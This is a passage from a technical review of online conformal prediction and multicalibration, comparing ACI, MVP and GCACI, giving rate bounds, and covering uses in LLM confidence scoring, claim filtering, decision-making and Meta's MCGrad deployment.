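The main competing method for data streams is Adaptive Conformal Inference (ACI), which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. In its simplest form, the threshold rises by 0.9η after a miss and falls by 0.1η after a hit, where η is a fixed step size. The threshold's total change therefore equals η times the difference between the number of misses and 10% of the number of rounds. This difference stays bounded because the threshold can never move more than one step outside the range of the scores. A bound stated in *The cost of enforcing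 long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) implies that for η = 0.005 and scores between 0 and 1, the number of misses differs from 10% of the rounds by at most 201, however long the sequence.

Bastani and colleagues compared ACI and MVP on 5,283 daily prices of AMD shares from 2000 to 2020. A standard financial model predicted each day's volatility, measured as the square of the daily return. Both methods had overall coverage close to 90%, with ACI slightly closer, but MVP's thresholds were more stable.

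The researchers then defined 20 groups of days, those whose number is divisible by 1, by 2, and so on up to 20, and added separate noise to the returns for each group. Day 59's return therefore had noise added once, and day 60's had it added ten times. MVP's coverage stayed close to 90% in every group. ACI's was still on target overall but fell short in most other groups, by up to about 20 percentage points. This is as expected, because ACI has no information about the groups and its guarantee doesn't cover them.

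In the last test, the scores rose in a straight line from 0 to 0.5, so each score was higher than all earlier ones. Split conformal prediction would cover no labels here. ACI reached its target by outputting the full interval on most rounds and occasionally trying a lower threshold, which failed to cover the label. If the scores are distances from a prediction, ACI's intervals averaged 1.839 wide, close to the 1.8 that the cheat with trivial sets would produce. MVP's intervals averaged 0.526, and intervals reaching exactly to each true label would average 0.5.

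This failure depends on the version of ACI. The original version adjusts which quantile of past scores serves as the threshold, and on a rising sequence every past score is too low. The simple version could keep up with the scores because, with η = 0.005, its threshold rises by 0.0045 after a miss, while the scores rise by only about 0.0001 per round. Still, ACI's guarantee does not rule out trivial sets, whereas MVP's does.

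### Regret and coverage

ACI's update is online gradient descent, a standard learning algorithm known for its low regret, applied to pinball loss. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold chosen in hindsight, and it is low if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that ACI's coverage does not follow from its low regret.

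One counterexample shows that low regret does not guarantee coverage. The coverage target is 50%, and the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1. An algorithm alternates between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9, so its threshold is always 0.1 below the score and it never covers. Its pinball loss is only 0.05 per round. The best fixed thresholds are those between 0.5 and 1, and their average loss is 0.125, so the algorithm has negative regret.

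Low regret ensures coverage when the scores are independent draws from one smooth distribution and the algorithm ignores the features. But coverage within groups requires thresholds that depend on the features, and low regret can then fail to ensure coverage even when the draws are independent. This can happen, for example, when one type of patient always has a score of 0.5 and the other always has a score of 1.

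Swap regret corrects the comparison by allowing a different replacement for each threshold value the algorithm used. It measures how much lower the algorithm's loss could have been with the best such replacements. In the example, replacing every 0.4 with 0.5 and every 0.9 with 1 removes all of the loss, so the swap regret is high.

Low swap regret means that on the rounds with threshold v, no other constant would have had a much lower pinball loss. Pinball loss is smallest at the target quantile, so v must be close to that quantile of the scores on those rounds, and coverage there must be close to the target. The converse also holds, so low swap regret and threshold-calibrated coverage are equivalent under a smoothness assumption that rules out both clusters and gaps in the scores. Likewise, low swap regret within groups is equivalent to multivalid coverage, so existing algorithms for group-wise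 swap regret can be used to produce prediction sets.

Bounding another stricter form of regret, called "linearized" regret, ensures coverage overall, though not for each threshold. Linearized regret replaces each round's pinball loss with a straight line that has the same slope at the chosen threshold. For a 90% target, the slope is 0.1 after a hit and −0.9 after a miss, so the slopes add up to the running coverage error. If that sum were large, some extreme fixed threshold would beat the algorithm by a wide margin, so a bound on linearized regret against every fixed threshold also bounds the coverage error. *A Black-Box Reduction from Regret to Multi-Level Coverage* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) extended this result to several coverage targets at once.

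### A multi-group version of ACI

Ramalingam and colleagues also generalised ACI to overlapping groups. Their algorithm, GCACI, adds up one amount per group, as BatchGCP does. After a miss, it adds 0.9η to the amount of every group that contains the case, and after a hit, it subtracts 0.1η from those amounts. Each amount is again a tally, so the coverage error in a group equals the size of its amount divided by the product of η and the group's number of rounds. They proved that the amounts grow at most like √T, and they conjecture much slower growth for ordinary yes-or-no groups.

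They compared GCACI with MVP on the noisy AMD data, on measurements of aircraft wings, and on census data that switched from California to Pennsylvania. The census test included the small race categories that the MVP experiments had left out. GCACI's coverage converged much faster in all three tests, and MVP did not fully converge for some of the smaller groups. GCACI's amounts stayed small throughout, so its error for a group shrank roughly like 1/n, where n is the number of rounds in that group.

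GCACI solves an easier problem because it does not guarantee coverage at each threshold. The comparison also measured coverage but not the size of the prediction sets. With its step size of 1, a single miss raises the threshold by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so coverage can converge quickly while the sets swing between containing nearly everything and very little.

Such swings result partly from tight control. Even with ideal sets, the number of misses fluctuates by about √T, so an algorithm that keeps the count within narrower limits must deviate from those sets. Gui and colleagues proved this for overall coverage. An algorithm can guarantee an error of order 1/√T on every sequence and still match the error rate of split conformal prediction on independent draws, but any faster guarantee makes it worse on such data.

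GCACI also requires a step size chosen in advance. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (Bharti, Pal and colleagues, 2026) removes this choice with an algorithm called POGO, which sets each group's amount by a betting scheme. For groups that keep appearing, POGO's coverage error shrinks like √(log T / T).

### The best possible rate

In *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), Collina and colleagues established the best possible worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors, for online multicalibrated predictions of averages. They proved that the cumulative error, which is the ECE multiplied by the number of rounds T, must grow like T^(2/3). The average error then shrinks like T^(−1/3), which matches the ε⁻³ rate of the batch setting.

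To see where the rate comes from, suppose a forecaster knows the true probability in every round. If the probabilities all differ and the forecaster announces them exactly, each forecast is used only once, so no errors cancel. The forecaster therefore rounds to m values, which adds a total bias of up to T/m. Each value is used about T/m times and accumulates random noise of about √(T/m), which adds up to about √(mT) over all values. For T = 1,000,000 rounds, choosing m = 100 makes the bias bound and the noise both about 10,000, which is T^(2/3).

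For plain calibration, forecasters can do slightly better by deviating from the true probabilities so that errors cancel. Dagan and colleagues proved that the best rate lies between T^0.54389 and slightly less than T^(2/3). Three disjoint groups remove this advantage if membership may depend on the prediction as well as the features. In the proof, the features reveal the true probability, and the groups consist of the rounds with forecasts clearly above it, clearly below it, and close to it. If forecasts deviate often, bias builds up in one of the first two groups. If deviations are rare, most forecasts are close to the true probability, and noise of order T^(2/3) accumulates in the third group.

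If the groups depend only on features and their number k is fixed, the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each of the 2^k combinations of groups and keep the better rate. With about (log T)³ such groups, the T^(2/3) bound applies again.

These bounds describe the worst sequences. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, including Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the T^(2/3) guarantee but does better on easy data. The algorithm starts with a coarse grid of predictions and splits an interval only after using it often. If there are no groups and the outcomes have a constant mean, the cumulative error grows like √T, which for a million rounds is about 1,000, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3). If the mean changes but is constant within each of J stretches, the error grows like √(JT).

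## Uses in language models and decisions, and whether the method is needed

Groups are easy to define in census and medical data, which contain features such as age and sex. Questions put to a language model have no such features, although the model may be far more reliable on some subjects than on others. A confidence score that is calibrated overall could still be too high for citations of theorems in functional analysis and too low for the capitals of US states, because the two errors cancel out in the average.

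### Confidence scores for language models

To prevent this, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied multicalibration to the estimated chance that an answer is correct. Roth is one of the authors. In their main experiments, they ask the model whether its answer is true or false. The starting score is the probability of the word "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". They then form groups in two ways:

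- **Clustering.** A text encoder turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm sorts the questions into clusters, using these numbers and the starting score.
- **Self-annotation.** The language model answers yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or requires high-school knowledge. These groups are easier to interpret, but the extra queries cost time and money, and the model may annotate badly.

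The standard algorithm patches the answers in one group that share a predicted value, and very few of these may be labelled. If only five are labelled and the true rate of correct answers is 50%, at least four will be correct about 19% of the time, and the patch will then raise the score to 80% or more. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this overfitting with three changes. They patch larger sets, each containing all answers in a group whose score is at or below some value, or at or above it. Because scores vary within these sets, the method fits a two-parameter curve to each set instead of adding a constant. It also stops when the next set is too small or when a patch no longer lowers the squared error on separate validation data.

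They tested the method on six question-answering datasets and four open models from 2022 and 2023, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The table gives the mean squared error for three of the datasets, averaged over the models, when the groups were formed by clustering.

| | MMLU (exam questions) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.305 | 0.476 | 0.280 |
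| Standard patching | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.208 |
| Improved patching | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.197 |
| One adjustable amount per group | 0.224 | 0.205 | 0.198 |
| Two-parameter curve, no groups | 0.228 | 0.204 | 0.201 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary calibration, and groups add little. The scores also remained only mildly informative, since a constant score of 50% has an error of 0.25. On MathQA, a set of mathematical problems, every method except standard patching had an error of 0.173 and correctly classified 77.8% of answers as right or wrong. If 22% of the answers were right, giving every answer a 22% chance of being right would produce the same figures.

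The evidence for using groups is somewhat stronger within individual subjects. On the law questions in MMLU, improved patching reduced the typical calibration error from about 36 percentage points to 9, while the curve without groups reduced it to 10. Improved patching had the lower error in all 16 subjects, usually by a small margin. The largest difference was in security, where the typical error was about 15 points with improved patching and 19 with the curve. These results may not carry over to today's much stronger models. The guarantee also covers only prompts that resemble the calibration data, not adversarial ones.

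### Removing doubtful claims without breaking an argument

Because a long answer may be only partly right, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) used split conformal prediction to delete doubtful claims, so that the remaining text is free of errors with a chosen probability. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, including Roth, 2025) showed that deleting claims this way can ruin a chain of reasoning. In its example, a language model derives two expressions for the slope of a line and then sets "these" equal. Deleting the second expression leaves the later step true but no longer supported by the text before it.

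They therefore require coherent factuality, which means that every remaining claim must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. Their method has four steps:

1. One language model splits the answer into claims, and another draws a graph of which claims depend on which.
2. Each claim gets a risk score. GPT-4 answers the question five more times, and claims that rarely reappear count as risky. A variant also takes into account the risk of the claims that depend on it.
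3. For each possible risk limit, the method keeps the claims within the limit and then removes any claim that depends on a missing one.
4. Split conformal prediction uses labelled answers to choose the limit, so that at least 90% of new filtered answers, for example, are coherent and correct.

On competition problems from the MATH dataset, the method kept about 80% of the claims while reaching 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of the claims at 85% coherent factuality. Claim-by-claim deletion missed the coherence targets. GPT's original answers had an error rate of 28%. When GPT filled the gaps in answers filtered at the 90% target, the error rate fell to 10.9% with the new method and to 16.6% with claim-by-claim deletion.

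The method suits arguments better than lists of facts. The graphs made no sense for biographies, whose facts do not build on one another. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for long arguments. The guarantee is marginal, so it could fail for geometry problems while holding overall. Liu and Wu (2024) had used the techniques of Jung and colleagues to obtain guarantees for groups when claims are judged one at a time.

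### Acting on forecasts

People can base decisions directly on a calibrated forecast. Suppose a treatment prevents a harm of 1 if the patient has a disease, and its side effects cause a harm of 0.2 whether or not the patient has it. Among patients with a calibrated risk forecast of v, a share v have the disease, so treating them reduces harm by v − 0.2 per patient on average. For a user who cares about average results, the best rule that uses only the forecast is therefore to treat everyone with a forecast above 0.2.

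When a forecast covers many outcomes at once, the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani, Roth and colleagues (2025) therefore studied how to act when forecasts satisfy only some calibration conditions. Their rule picks the policy with the best worst-case result across all the relationships between forecasts and true averages that those conditions allow. The rule ignores the forecasts when there are no conditions and treats them as correct when they are fully calibrated.

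Trusting the forecasts is the best policy in this sense under a much weaker condition, decision calibration. For each action, the forecasts must be right on average among the cases for which that action looks best. In the example, these groups are the patients with forecasts above 0.2 and those with forecasts of 0.2 or below. Trusting the forecasts then gives the same average result whatever else is true, because the result depends only on how many of the treated patients have the disease. Every forecast might be exactly right, and then no policy does better than trusting them, so no policy can have a better worst case.

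A single forecaster can be decision-calibrated for many users at once, who can then each act on the forecasts directly. Without decision calibration, the cautious rule may differ from acting on the forecasts directly. Suppose the forecasts between 0.1 and 0.3 average 0.22 and are only known to be right on average across that range. A doctor following the cautious rule then acts as if the risk were 0.22 for all these patients, and treats even those with a forecast of 0.15.

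The researchers tested the cautious rule on bike-sharing and housing data, assuming that the forecast's errors are uncorrelated with the forecast, a weak condition that training on squared error provides automatically. On ordinary test data for bike sharing, trusting the forecast gave a utility of 0.474 and the cautious rule 0.463. When the researchers changed the outcomes to hurt trust as much as the condition allowed, trust gave 0.393 and the cautious rule 0.412. The housing data showed the same pattern. The cautious rule therefore lost little utility on ordinary data, but the adverse outcomes were artificial, so the experiment does not show how often the rule would do better in practice.

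### One predictor for many loss functions

Decision calibration requires knowing which decisions the forecasts will inform. Omniprediction, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead covers a family of loss functions. An omnipredictor is a single model whose predictions can be adapted to any loss in the family with little computation. After this adaptation, its average loss must be nearly as low as that of the best model in a chosen benchmark class. Two hospitals with different treatment costs could share one predictor and apply different cutoffs.

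Multicalibration yields omniprediction if the groups, or more generally the weights on cases, represent the benchmark models. When the outcome is yes-or-no, multicalibration makes each benchmark model's output uncorrelated with the outcome among cases with the same prediction. As Jessica Hullman explained in a 2024 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the benchmark models then have no extra predictive power. If the loss is convex, as squared error is, replacing a benchmark model's varying outputs on those cases with their average cannot raise the expected loss. So for each prediction, some constant output does at least as well as the benchmark model, and the adaptation step only has to choose the best constant for the loss in question.

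Omniprediction does not require full multicalibration and can be achieved with less data. A more direct method requires the predictor to pass only the tests that matter for the chosen losses. Each test checks whether real outcomes can be distinguished from outcomes simulated with the predicted probabilities. To reach error ε, this method needs about 1/ε² cases, multiplied by a measure of the complexity of the losses and benchmark models, while multicalibration needs about 1/ε³. Okoroafor and colleagues reached the lower rate with randomised predictors in 2025, and Noarov and Roth matched it with deterministic ones in 2026.

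### Does multicalibration improve ordinary models?

Hullman also observed that the field had far fewer experiments than conformal prediction, and that some medical researchers considered calibration at such a fine level unrealistic. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They also varied the share of labelled data held back for patching, since those data could not be used for training.

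They compared the original patching algorithm and a family of algorithms from 2023 with isotonic regression, a standard calibration method that ignores groups and has no settings to tune. The table gives the worst group's calibration error in four of the tests. MEPS is a medical survey.

| | No correction | Original patching | 2023 family | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, MEPS | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
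| Naive Bayes, MEPS | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

Multicalibration did little for tabular models that were already well calibrated. The differences for the neural network on MEPS were within the variation between runs, and gains on three other tabular datasets were at most 0.01. On the fifth, a dataset of mortgage applications, multicalibration lowered the worst-group error of these models by 0.03 to 0.07, but it also lowered the neural network's accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Poorly calibrated models such as naive Bayes gained much more, though isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much. The original algorithm's results on MEPS were identical for all six types of model, presumably because its best setting used all the data for patching and left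 none for training.

Large language and image models benefited more often. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six tests, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression reduced it in four.

Ordinary training can make patches unnecessary. Each patch lowers squared error, so a model that has already minimised this error over a rich enough class needs none. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea for neural networks, but its proof assumes idealised training, so experiments are still needed.

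Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking the worst-group error. On their evidence, multicalibration is worth trying if that error remains too high. The multicalibration algorithms were sensitive to their settings, and a full search over those settings could take hours.

Later work has tried to make multicalibration more efficient and less sensitive. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) replaces repeated rounding with a sum of small decision trees. Its experiments include text and images because the tabular results were weak. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) asked again whether multicalibration justifies the data it takes away from training. They analysed a method that rounds only once, at the end, and proved when it achieves multicalibration.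 But avoiding repeated rounding does not necessarily reduce the data needed, because the method requires a more complex learner.

### Deployment at Meta

The method they analysed is modelled on MCGrad, which Meta uses in production. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue that companies rarely used multicalibration because existing algorithms were slow, could harm accuracy and required a list of groups. MCGrad requires only a list of features, and it trains decision trees on these and the model's current prediction. A tree can therefore find, for example, American adults with predictions between 0.2 and 0.3 and correct those predictions, much as a patch would. Since this changes the predictions, MCGrad repeats the process until the loss on validation data stops falling.

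On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of logistic regression by 56% on average, measured over a large, automatically generated collection of groups. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10%. On a short list of hand-picked groups, MCGrad reduced the error by 54%, and the 2025 tree method, which took the list as input, reduced it by 51%. Some of MCGrad's advantage may come from learning patterns that logistic regression cannot represent, since it also improved predictive performance.

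Tax and colleagues report that MCGrad runs on hundreds of Meta's models and produces over a million predictions per second. In live tests on 27 models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard calibration method, on 24. In a separate evaluation on 120 production models, it improved log loss, a measure of predictive accuracy, for 88.7% and overall calibration for 86%. The median reduction was 54% in calibration error but only 1.4% in log loss. A few models got worse, which the researchers attribute mostly to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data. These production figures show that the method has commercial value, but they measure performance over all cases, so they don't show whether it protected any particular group.

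### Who chooses the groups

Someone has to choose which groups to protect, because no imperfect model can be calibrated on every possible group. As Hansen and colleagues point out, the cases a model gets wrong themselves form a group on which it is miscalibrated. They chose groups by attributes that they expected practitioners to consider sensitive, such as race, sex and age. For online comments, they used words such as "Muslim" and "Black". They also excluded groups with less than 0.5% of the data, since the algorithms overfit on very small groups. A minority below such a cutoff gets no guarantee of its own, even if it has a strong claim to protection.

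The choice of groups can be partly automated. Detommaso and colleagues had a language model draw up the categories of questions for most of their datasets, and MCGrad's users choose the features from which its trees form groups. Both approaches can find problems that nobody thought to list, but neither can correct for a characteristic missing from the data. A hospital that does not record ethnicity cannot directly multicalibrate by ethnicity, because the algorithm must know which groups each new patient belongs to.

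Calibration does not ensure equal treatment, even for listed groups, because the rate of wrongly refused loans, for example, may still differ between them. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022), which Roth co-wrote, handles requirements for equal treatment in a separate step. For several fairness constraints, the best decision rule compares the prediction with a cutoff, and one parameter per group is enough to set the cutoffs, even when groups overlap.

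The guarantee is weaker for individuals. A particular answer from a language model is either right or wrong, so a score of 70% means that about 70% of the answers with that score are right, not that this answer has a 70% chance of being right. Different models can also be calibrated for the same groups and disagree about the same person. One model might use blood pressure and give a patient a 10% risk, while another uses a blood test and gives the same patient 40%. With a treatment cutoff of 20%, only the second forecast implies treatment, and multicalibration does not determine which forecast to follow.
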